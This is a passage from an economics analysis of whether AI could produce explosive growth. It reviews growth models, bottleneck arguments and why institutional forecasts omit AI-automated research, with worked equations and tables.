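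With a ratio of one third, automating research across the economy would not produce lasting acceleration. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run technology growth would rise from a third of population growth to half of it. If population grows at 1 percent a year, that is a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

There could still be a burst of rapid growth along the way. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of computing power has doubled about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. Trammell and Korinek suggest that such a burst might last long enough for researchers to find ways to automate production too, which would make the acceleration permanent.

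The high ratios for chips and software are less certain than they look. The figure of 5 counts only research inside the chip industry, so the true ratio is lower if chipmakers also benefited from advances elsewhere. How fast growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. The *GATE* paper sets λ at about 0.4, based on the development of the chess program Stockfish, for which the best data were available. Its default β is 0.077 for chips and 0.32 for software, so the difference is 0.32 for chips but only 0.08 for software. At 0.08, software would have to improve about three trillion-fold before its growth rate rose tenfold.

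Software may not have that much room to improve. The paper's estimates of the remaining gain in software efficiency range from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. If the lowest estimate is right, the 360-fold improvement in the faster case would be impossible.

Estimates from human research may not apply to AI research either. Extra funding for human research buys more people, who communicate slowly, whereas extra funding for AI research could buy one larger system that considers more ideas together, which might raise λ or lower β. But AI researchers may need data that only a larger economy can generate, or experiments that have to run one after another. If experiments limit the speed of research, technology growth has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are.

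Trammell and Korinek also raise a problem with incentives. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit until a better one arrives. If better ones arrive within months, the investment no longer pays. In one model they discuss, partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

### Automating both production and research

The conditions are much easier to meet when AI takes over production as well. Let α measure how strongly output responds to capital: if α is 0.35, 1 percent more capital gives 0.35 percent more output. Trammell and Korinek combine the two kinds of automation as follows:

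1. Output is proportional to A × K^α.
2. If people save a steady share of output, K grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
3. If machines do the research, K takes the place of R, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β).

Growth therefore accelerates if λ/(1−α) is greater than β, which is the same as:

λ/β + α > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same condition, that α + λ/β must exceed 1. They use 0.32 for λ/β, so α has to exceed 0.68. At today's α of about 0.35, the sum is 0.67 and growth does not accelerate. If machines could do all work, α would be close to 1, or 0.95 after allowing for natural resources, and the sum would be about 1.3. Even a λ/β of 0.1 would then be enough. Tasks that AI cannot do would keep α lower, so the argument is strongest for complete automation.

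*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to several research sectors that help one another. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, even if no single sector would meet this condition alone.

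They then run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something outside the model must intervene by then. The 5 percent figure is more informative than the date, because it suggests that software research could start an acceleration while people still did nearly all other work. The result holds even if AI cannot do some tasks, as long as automation advances quickly enough.

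The financial part of the loop also works inside a single company. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI companies already earn revenue from better models and spend it on computing power for the next ones. AI progress could therefore accelerate before GDP growth does.

### GATE

GATE, whose 30 percent growth rate is at the top of Cunningham's table, uses these ideas to simulate the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on chips and software. The resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

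The only technologies that improve in GATE are chips and AI software. AI discovers no new drugs or materials, so explosive growth in the model comes mostly from AI replacing labour. The paper describes this omission as a possible source of underestimates. If the model included every kind of research, growth would accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve.

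In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. They then assume that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With all three obstacles in place, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation.

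The model does poorly on investment, which can already be compared with reality. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest actual commitments, was for $500 billion. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the planner's spending only to 15 percent of output. The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They suggest that the world may be investing too little and that investors may see something the model lacks, but they cannot say which explanation matters most. An error this large makes GATE poor evidence about timing, though it is better evidence that growth could speed up a great deal before AI can do everything.

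### How likely the modellers think it is

Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. They argue, without giving a date, that automated production will probably lead to rapid growth at some point, even if machines that can do all work stay expensive. As long as wages keep rising, such machines will eventually cost less than people.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and rate how likely each is to prevent it. They find five "unlikely" to do so: regulation, inputs such as land and energy that cannot expand fast enough, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI behave as intended, and faulty economic statistics. They call the other four "very unlikely": research turning out harder than expected, people preferring goods made by humans, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and the limits of physics.

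To rate the objection about land and energy, for example, they start with the history of growth. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold from the agricultural era before population growth became a limit. Assuming one new limit per thirtyfold acceleration, they estimate a 40 percent chance that another appears before growth rises tenfold. They then lower the estimate to well below 40 percent because energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold.

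If automation is slow, its effect on annual growth depends on how long the transition takes. A 10,000-fold rise in output over eighty years would average only 12 percent growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take thirty to forty years. Over forty years, the same rise would average 26 percent a year. They expect automating the last tasks to bring the largest gains, so growth could pass 30 percent near the end.

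Several small risks can still add up to a large one, and the models describe conditions no one has observed. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. But their introduction gives about even odds that both automation and explosive growth will happen. The two even-odds estimates agree only if such AI is almost certain to arrive by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson's estimate was 30 percent, also assuming AI becomes advanced enough.

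Potlogea and Ho think the GATE results should raise people's estimates of the probability of explosive growth, but they would distrust any estimate below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives separate odds that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating AI progress after AI research is automated. The odds are about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for the production of more chips. Faster AI progress does not guarantee 30 percent growth in world output.

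All these probabilities are personal judgements, and most come from a small group of researchers who share methods and data. The equations support the narrower claim that if machines can do nearly all work cheaply, explosive growth follows from ordinary growth theory with ordinary parameter values. Growth theory is much less useful for predicting whether and when such machines will exist.

Economic data through 2025 contained little sign of the conditions for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek repeated a set of tests by the economist William Nordhaus and found that growth was not rising, that machines still complemented workers more than they replaced them, and that information technology was not coming to dominate the capital stock. These results are evidence against an acceleration already under way in production, but much weaker evidence against one that starts in AI research, because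 it could progress far inside a few companies before it affected national statistics.

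## How institutional forecasts treat automated research

Task-based estimates leave out research, which would be one of their easiest omissions to fix. A forecaster would need one figure for how much AI raises research output and another for how much that speeds up productivity growth. None of the six main documents in this debate contains such a calculation. Five are the estimates already described, from Goldman Sachs, Acemoglu, the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank. The sixth is a BIS bulletin for central banks, *AI and the global economy* by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026).

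| Document | Research channel | How the authors treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | Absent | They name "two main channels": workers use the time AI saves them, and displaced workers find new jobs |
| Acemoglu | Prose only | He sets aside the possibility that AI changes how science works |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD | Prose only | They add up three effects, none of them research, and remark elsewhere that lasting growth depends on innovation |
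| Cerutti and colleagues, IMF | Prose only | They credit other economists with pointing to "accelerated idea generation" |
| World Bank | Prose only | Its economists mention "accelerating scientific discovery" in other people's projections and list the subject for further research |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, BIS | Absent | They attribute productivity gains to the automation of cognitive tasks |

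The IMF phrase comes from a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, written by the same economists as the paper. They mention idea generation when describing Aghion and Bunel's work, then explain that their own estimate links TFP to exposure, preparedness and access to AI.

### Scientists as a cost

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 36 percent of the work in life, physical and social science and 37 percent in architecture and engineering, compared with 25 percent across all occupations. But their calculation treats an hour saved in a laboratory the same as an hour saved in a payroll office, and it doesn't include the better technology that more science would lead to.

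The same is true of their scenario with much more powerful AI, which can do tasks up to difficulty level 6. Their examples of level 6 tasks include working out how a virus reacts to a new drug and interpreting a complex physics experiment. Labour productivity grows 2.9 percentage points a year faster in this scenario, and any gains from new drugs or discoveries would be additional.

Hulten's formula weights research by what it costs and leaves out its effect on later technology. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on research and development. If AI doubled what each research dollar produced, the formula would count this as a 50 percent cost saving on 3.5 percent of the economy, or a one-time TFP gain of about 1.75 percent.

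Later documents rely on estimates that mostly leave out automated research. Aldasoro and colleagues give 0.5 percentage points a year as the median estimate of AI's effect on TFP growth, and the first of the World Bank's three scenarios uses 0.6 points, the midpoint of the literature. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, TFP grows by 2.7 percent a year, but its economists took that rate from the strongest decade in the historical record, so it is unclear how much of the growth would come from automated research. The omission matters less in the BIS bulletin, which is mainly about investment, trade and inflation over the next few years.

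### Two views inside the OECD

The OECD's case is odd because its economists have written at length about AI in research. Its 2024 paper *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity, Distribution and Growth* calls AI a "method of invention". The paper argues that AI could raise the growth rate by boosting research, whereas ordinary automation raises productivity mostly once. It cites a survey of 1,600 researchers in which more than 80 percent expected AI to become useful or essential to their work within ten years, and only 4 percent doubted that it would be of any use.

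Francesco Filippucci and Peter Gal helped write both that paper and the OECD's growth estimates, which leave the effect out. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) again multiply the gain per task by exposure and adoption. They mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, as one possible future and cite Trammell and Korinek for the accelerating growth it might bring, but they don't include that future in any of their three scenarios. Their OECD colleagues Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) concluded in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* that generative AI could improve productivity substantially, "notably through the innovation-spawning channel".

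A footnote in the OECD's 2024 paper comes close to a research scenario. It examines the estimate by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that faster innovation would raise productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. If growth is proportional to research output, researchers would have to become two-thirds more productive. The paper calls this fairly optimistic because Baily and his co-authors assume a gain of only 30 percent for cognitive work in general, and because new inventions take time to spread.

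Both objections are fair, but they only justify using a smaller number. If researchers also gain 30 percent, the footnote's method gives 0.45 percentage points a year (0.3 × 1.5). In 2024, the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 points to US labour productivity growth. Including the research effect would have roughly doubled the low end and raised the high end by half. A delay before new inventions spread would reduce the addition, though not to zero.

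### The reasons for leaving research out

Goldman Sachs and the BIS do not explain why their forecasts leave out automated research. Most of the reasons other forecasters give are lack of evidence or lack of time.

The World Bank lists AI-driven scientific discovery among the subjects that need more study before anyone can say how gains on single tasks add up to growth. The OECD working paper limits its estimate to current AI with a few additions, because its authors think it is too early to judge what newer systems will do. This was reasonable in 2023 and 2024 because almost nobody had measured how much AI helps a research team.

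Gazzani and Natoli (2024), in *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation*, scored US patents for how much AI they contain. When the AI content of new patents rises, industrial production and TFP increase after a delay, and consumer prices fall slightly. This shows that AI innovation can affect the whole economy, but it does not give forecasters an estimate of the effect of automated research, because a patent for an AI product counts as AI innovation even if people did all the research behind it.

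Forecasters have also used weak evidence for other inputs. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and the IMF paper on Europe, for example, all use a 23 percent adoption rate from computer vision. By the same standard, a forecaster could have assumed that researchers would see the 30 percent gain found in experiments on writing and customer service. Leaving research out amounts to assuming a gain of zero, and the forecasters present no evidence for that either.

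Some forecasters argue that research takes too long to matter within the forecast period. Acemoglu considers large AI-driven advances in science unlikely within ten years. The IMF paper on Europe covers only five years because of concern about longer-term effects. *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence*, from the commercial bank Santander, describes innovation as a potentially larger but more uncertain source of productivity growth. It expects today's "more modest technologies" to shape the next decade.

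The strength of this argument depends on the kind of research. A new drug takes about ten years to develop, so one that AI helps to design in 2027 may add little to output before 2037. Better AI software can reach users within months. A forecaster could assume a long delay for medicine and a short one for software.

The argument also doesn't work for forecasts that run much longer than ten years. The World Bank's scenarios extend to 2039. According to Cunningham's summary, Penn Wharton's estimate runs to 2075 and still includes no new products.

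Diminishing returns to research would be a better reason than either of these, since Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that they are strong in the US economy. The 2024 OECD paper cites their work to argue that AI could help overcome the problem. But even strong diminishing returns allow a large gain over ten years, as the scenario below shows.

### What AI could do in research by late 2026

Forecasters now have much more evidence. It is strongest in mathematics, where AI solved many open problems in 2026, as the LessWrong writer djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026).

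AI did much worse when researchers tested it on AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that one model recovered 15 percent of the gain from a human method and another recovered 2 percent.

Kirgis and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that agents could do the engineering but produced results that experts rejected.

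One likely reason for the difference is how easily the answer can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Developing a new training method requires expensive experiments, and someone has to decide which are worth running and whether the results mean anything. Most of the research that raises TFP, in medicine, materials or engineering, also depends on experiments. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence of how fast productivity will grow. But they show that AI can produce original research, so the assumption that AI has no effect on research is now hard to defend.

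AI's weak results in AI research matter more for explosive growth, because that is where AI could speed up its own improvement. A cautious forecaster would therefore still assume that people do much of that research.

The World Bank and the BIS published their reports in June and July 2026, before most of this evidence appeared. Timing will not justify leaving it out of future editions. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, a note on a December 2025 workshop, already names accelerated research and development as one way AI could restructure the economy.

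### A cautious research scenario

A forecaster who didn't want to predict fully automated research could still publish a scenario in which AI doubles research capacity. If, for example, engineering takes half of a researcher's time and AI takes over all of it, the researcher can finish twice as many projects, but no more than that, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones for the general point that hard-to-improve steps limit what AI can add to research.

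The standard model of research, introduced above, turns a rise in research capacity into productivity growth. Let m be the factor by which AI multiplies research input, g normal TFP growth and t the number of years. The exponent λ again measures how strongly growth responds to research effort, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the rise happens at once and human research continues on its old path, then:

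TFP relative to the baseline = [m^λ − (m^λ − 1) × e^(−βgt)]^(1/β)

Suppose normal TFP growth is 1 percent a year, and use Bloom's cautious ratio of one third for λ/β. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, λ is 1 and β is 3. Doubling research then raises TFP growth from 1 to 2 percent at first. Ideas become harder to find as technology moves ahead of the baseline, and by the tenth year growth has fallen to about 1.6 percent. The total gain over ten years is:

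[2 − 1 × e^(−0.3)]^(1/3) = 1.26^(1/3) = 1.08

TFP is therefore 8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If there is a lot of duplication, with λ at 0.4 as in the GATE paper and β at 1.2, the gain is 3 percent. The table gives the results for other factors.

| Research input multiplied by | TFP gain after ten years, much duplication | TFP gain after ten years, no duplication | Extra TFP growth a year |
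|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1% | 2.5% | 0.1 to 0.3 pp |
| 2 | 3% | 8% | 0.3 to 0.8 pp |
| 10 | 14% | 49% | 1.3 to 4.1 pp |
| 100 | 48% | 199% | 4.0 to 11.7 pp |

Doubling research adds 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates the whole effect of AI on US TFP growth at up to 0.9 points. A modest research scenario could therefore add almost as much as all the other effects of AI in an optimistic institutional estimate. If new ideas took five years to affect productivity, the ten-year gain would be about half as large, at 1.5 to 4.4 percent. The upper end of that range is still well above the 1.75 percent from Hulten's formula.

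The doubling raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate. With a ratio of one third, TFP ends up 26 percent above the baseline (2^(1/3) = 1.26) after many decades, and growth returns to 1 percent. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that better research adds a full percentage point to growth forever, which would require that ideas not become harder to find. The OECD paper is right to call their scenario optimistic on this point.

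None of the results in the table amounts to explosive growth, and even a hundredfold increase in research would leave growth in the middle band. So an institution could have included a research scenario without publishing a figure its readers would find absurd.

The result changes if research capacity keeps growing. Suppose AI can do every part of research and total research capacity doubles each year, making it about a thousand times larger after ten years. The same equation, with the same diminishing returns, then gives TFP growth of 9 to 25 percent in the tenth year. Aghion and Bunel's investment multiplier of 1.5 would raise the upper figure to about 37 percent, though investment probably wouldn't have caught up by then. Computing power has recently doubled faster than once a year, so the most doubtful assumption is that AI can do every part of research, including the experiments.

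## The bottleneck argument for modest growth

If people still have to run the experiments, smarter AI can speed up research only so far. The best economic argument for modest growth extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Most products need many different tasks. When AI makes some of them almost free, the others still cost as much and take as long as before, so these bottlenecks limit output.

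Unlike most reasons for a low forecast, the bottleneck argument can hold even if AI is extremely good at what it does. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the argument explains most of the gap between what economists and AI researchers expect.

### How the limit works

The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 5 percent more of it. Economists usually combine the tasks with a constant-elasticity formula:

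Y = [(1 − s) × H^((σ−1)/σ) + s × M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of today's costs that goes to tasks AI can do. M is the output of those tasks, H the output of all the others, and Y total output, with each equal to 1 today. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / [(1 − s)/H + s/M]

If AI makes its tasks free, M grows without limit and s/M shrinks to nothing. With H still at 1, output is 1/(1 − s). Making 20 percent of tasks free therefore raises output by a quarter (1/0.8), making 50 percent free doubles it, and making 90 percent free multiplies it by ten. For other elasticities below 1, output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level:

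| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no limit, and making even one task free would send output to infinity.

The percentages are shares of cost, which can differ greatly from shares of tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023, while capital earned only 42 percent of the income.

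A finite improvement in AI's productivity is also enough to get most of the gain. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does half of all tasks by cost. If it becomes ten times as productive at them, output rises by 82 percent. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9 percent, because by then nearly all the remaining cost is in the other half.

The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and it became known as Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' wages have to compete with wages in factories and offices, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, activities like this take up a growing share of spending, and their slow productivity growth pulls down the average for the whole economy. In the example above, AI's half of the tasks falls to 9 percent of spending after the first tenfold improvement.

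Computers have followed this path. In his San Francisco Fed talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Chad Jones (2025) pointed out that the share of US GDP paid to computers fell from about 3 to 2 percent over 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a modern desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. US growth stayed near 2 percent throughout.

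That record fits the bottleneck argument but doesn't prove it. Jones also offers a different explanation, that new ideas are getting harder to find and that growth would have slowed without computers.

### Weak links

Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls bottlenecks "weak links". The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. His slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) give a more recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and there are now more radiologists, with higher pay.

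Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of the whole economy on this idea. They set σ at 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and in their model, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. If AI did half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, at no cost, GDP would rise by slightly less than 20 percent.

The model then lets automation spread through production and research together, which sets off the same kind of feedback as in the growth models above. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

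- In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth in income per person reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are 13 percent above the old trend.
- In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster than workers. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

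The most detailed model of weak links supports modest growth only in its slower version. Jones sums up the results in his slides as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" But the dates in the faster version are unreliable, because it puts growth in 2020 at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend.

The slow version is also closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the outcome depends on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. Growth explodes if this feedback is above 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as:

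[0.5 + 1.7/(1 − σ)] / 3

The 0.5 is the yearly improvement in workers' productivity, the 1.7 is the rate of automation, and the 3 is GDP growth, all in percent. The feedback is 0.98 when σ is 0.3, just below the threshold, and rises to 1.3 when σ is 0.5 and the rate of automation stays the same.

The rate of automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years, a step they call heroic. If the true rate is half as high, the measured gap between machines and workers in private business almost disappears.

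Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the blog's author expects at least 30 percent by then. The disagreement is mainly about what AI will be able to do, which is an input to the formula.

### Bottlenecks inside research

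Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies the same formula to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) to estimate how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress. About a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and buildings, and the rest pays people. With σ at 0.5, making that third infinitely productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25. If AI can improve only half of that third, because better software doesn't improve telescopes or centrifuges, the factor is 1.44.

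The gain is 2.25, larger than the 1.5 given by the formula 1/(1 − s), because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. When σ is 0.5, spending the savings this way squares the gain.

Taking over people's work makes a much bigger difference. If infinitely capable AI did the equipment's share of the work and a quarter of the tasks that researchers now do, progress would be four times as fast. If it did 90 percent of those tasks, progress would be 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over at least half of researchers' tasks, however capable it is. If AI took over 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach that tenfold acceleration. At 80 percent, they would have to become about ten times as productive.

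Jones bases the elasticity on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about 0.5. But that study measured how team members' contributions combine, and nobody knows whether the contributions of people and AI combine in the same way.

Jones also expects the gains to vary by field, with very large ones where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments take up much of the work, as in drug development. AI's record in 2026 fits his prediction for fields where nearly all the work is thinking. For the economy as a whole, he warns of a double bottleneck in which slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back total productivity.

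### Thinking and physical work

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching because someone has to be there. AI can replace people only in the intelligence sector. It can make physical work more productive, as a better recipe helps a cook, but that work still requires physical inputs such as a kitchen.

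Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, taken from estimates for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In one simulation, AI takes over the whole intelligence sector within five years, and the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off, because no more workers are left to move into the physical sector and its stock of machines and buildings is fixed. With an elasticity of 1.33, wages would eventually grow without limit.

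Kording and Marinescu use this to argue against a singularity, but output can rise a long way before it levels off. With their baseline settings, it can reach about 18 times what it would be if AI did no intelligence tasks. If AI already does 14 percent of those tasks, their rough figure for 2018, output can still rise about sixfold. That would mean growth of 20 percent a year if it took ten years, or 43 percent a year if it took five.

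Kording and Marinescu picked some of the settings only for illustration, so these multiples are not forecasts. Even if there is a limit on an economy's output, output can still grow explosively before reaching that limit.

### Evidence from software and from adoption

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI is very good at writing code and researchers can track the code until it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

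With all the tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more software. People still had to review the code and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, lower than the 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model.

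Users were another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

This is the best direct evidence for the argument so far, though it covers one industry over a few years. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. An elasticity estimated in a technology's first years may also be too low for a ten-year forecast, because companies have had little time to reorganise. The gain in releases has already grown, from 10 percent with autocomplete alone to 30 percent with all the tools.

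Other evidence suggests that companies adopt AI slowly. In surveys from late 2024 that Kording and Marinescu cite, Americans who used generative AI saved 5.4 percent of their working time, but the average across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was only 1.4 percent. The surveys predate most of the agents that Demirer and colleagues studied.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at the IMF's December 2025 workshop no longer saw cost as the main obstacle, because the price of using some leading models had fallen by more than 99 percent. They pointed instead to uncertain regulation, the cost of complying with it, slow-moving organisations and lack of trust. They also named energy, electricity grids and data centres as physical limits. These are informed opinions, and the note doesn't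 estimate how much growth each obstacle would prevent.

The obstacles affect a forecast in different ways. A shortage of electricity limits how much AI can produce until someone builds more power plants. A law that requires a doctor's signature reserves that task for humans as long as the law lasts. Slow adoption only delays the gains, although the delay can be long. Chad Jones notes, for example, that adopting electricity required new factory designs.

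### Ways around a bottleneck

The limit on output rises quickly as AI approaches full automation. With σ at 0.5, automating the first 50 percent of tasks doubles output, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent or from 95 to 97.5. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones's paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* concludes that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth speeds up.

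In the slow version of the model, these outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so modest growth today is weak evidence about whether the last bottlenecks are permanent. But the last tasks are probably last because they are hard to automate, so progress on the first 90 percent is a poor predictor of how long the rest will take.

Robots could remove the largest bottleneck, physical work. In his San Francisco talk, Chad Jones described how AI might design better robots in simulation and then control them in the real world. He saw no step at which this had to fail. Kording and Marinescu are more doubtful because robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fall of roughly 5 percent a year, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. But past robot prices would be a poor guide if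 the main thing robots lacked was intelligence.

High prices also attract workers and investment to a bottleneck. The basic formula keeps H at 1, as if workers replaced by AI then did nothing. If those workers and the capital they used moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, making half of all tasks free would raise output fourfold instead of twofold. Kording and Marinescu hold physical capital fixed but say that investment would probably flow to the bottleneck, which would raise wages further.

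This reply has limits too. An office worker can't become an electrician overnight, and hiring more people won't shorten a clinical trial that has to last five years. Baumol's own examples also count against the reply. A string quartet still needs four players, and live performance has been getting more expensive for generations.

### What the argument supports in a ten-year forecast

The table below uses the formula to show what share of today's costs AI would have to make free within ten years for average growth to reach each rate. It assumes that growth from other sources stays at 2 percent a year. The "stay" columns assume that displaced workers and capital add nothing, and the "move" columns assume that they shift to the remaining tasks.

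| Average growth over the decade | σ = 0.5, stay | σ = 0.5, move | σ = 0.3, stay | σ = 0.3, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 25% | 13% | 49% | 18% |
| 10 percent | 53% | 31% | 83% | 41% |
| 30 percent | 91% | 70% | 99.7% | 82% |

The bottom row is a good reason to doubt explosive growth by 2036. Even on the most favourable assumptions, explosive growth would require AI to do 70 percent of the economy's work at no cost and displaced workers to find equally productive jobs immediately. A forecaster who expects humans to keep doing most physical work for ten years can reasonably leave explosive growth out of the baseline, even if they expect AI to excel at everything else.

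The top row gives the institutions' forecasts much less support. If AI did a third of the economy's work for free, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth even in the harshest case, where σ is 0.3 and no one moves. That is more than Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points. With σ at 0.5 and full movement, growth would average more than 10 percent, well into the middle band.

Bottlenecks alone therefore cannot justify a forecast of a few tenths of a point. Task-based estimates are that low because they assume AI will take on few tasks or save little on each, and under Hulten's theorem the elasticity hardly matters for changes that small. A forecaster defending such a number has to argue that AI will remain limited or that companies will be slow to use it. Slow adoption is the easier of the two to defend for the next two or three years, but defending it for 2036 takes separate evidence,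 because the surveys and software data describe how companies used the AI of 2022 to 2026.

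## How official baselines are built

Most official baselines cover the next two or three years, when assuming slow AI adoption is easiest to defend. Most central banks forecast two or three years ahead. The IMF's best-known figures cover the current year and the next, although some of its projections, such as those for public debt, run about five years ahead. CBO's baseline covers ten years.

Forecasters at these institutions usually build a baseline in four steps:

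1. They fix assumptions about things they do not try to forecast, such as exchange rates and future laws.
2. They estimate potential growth, mostly from past trends in hours worked, investment and productivity.
3. They forecast the next few quarters from recent data, and then let growth return to its potential rate.
4. They adjust the result for anything they think the data and models miss, and publish a single path.

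AI can raise such a baseline in three ways. Companies' spending on AI appears in the recent data, any productivity gains so far are part of the trend, and staff can add future gains by judgement. Staff could include explosive growth only by judgement, since it has not yet appeared in any data.

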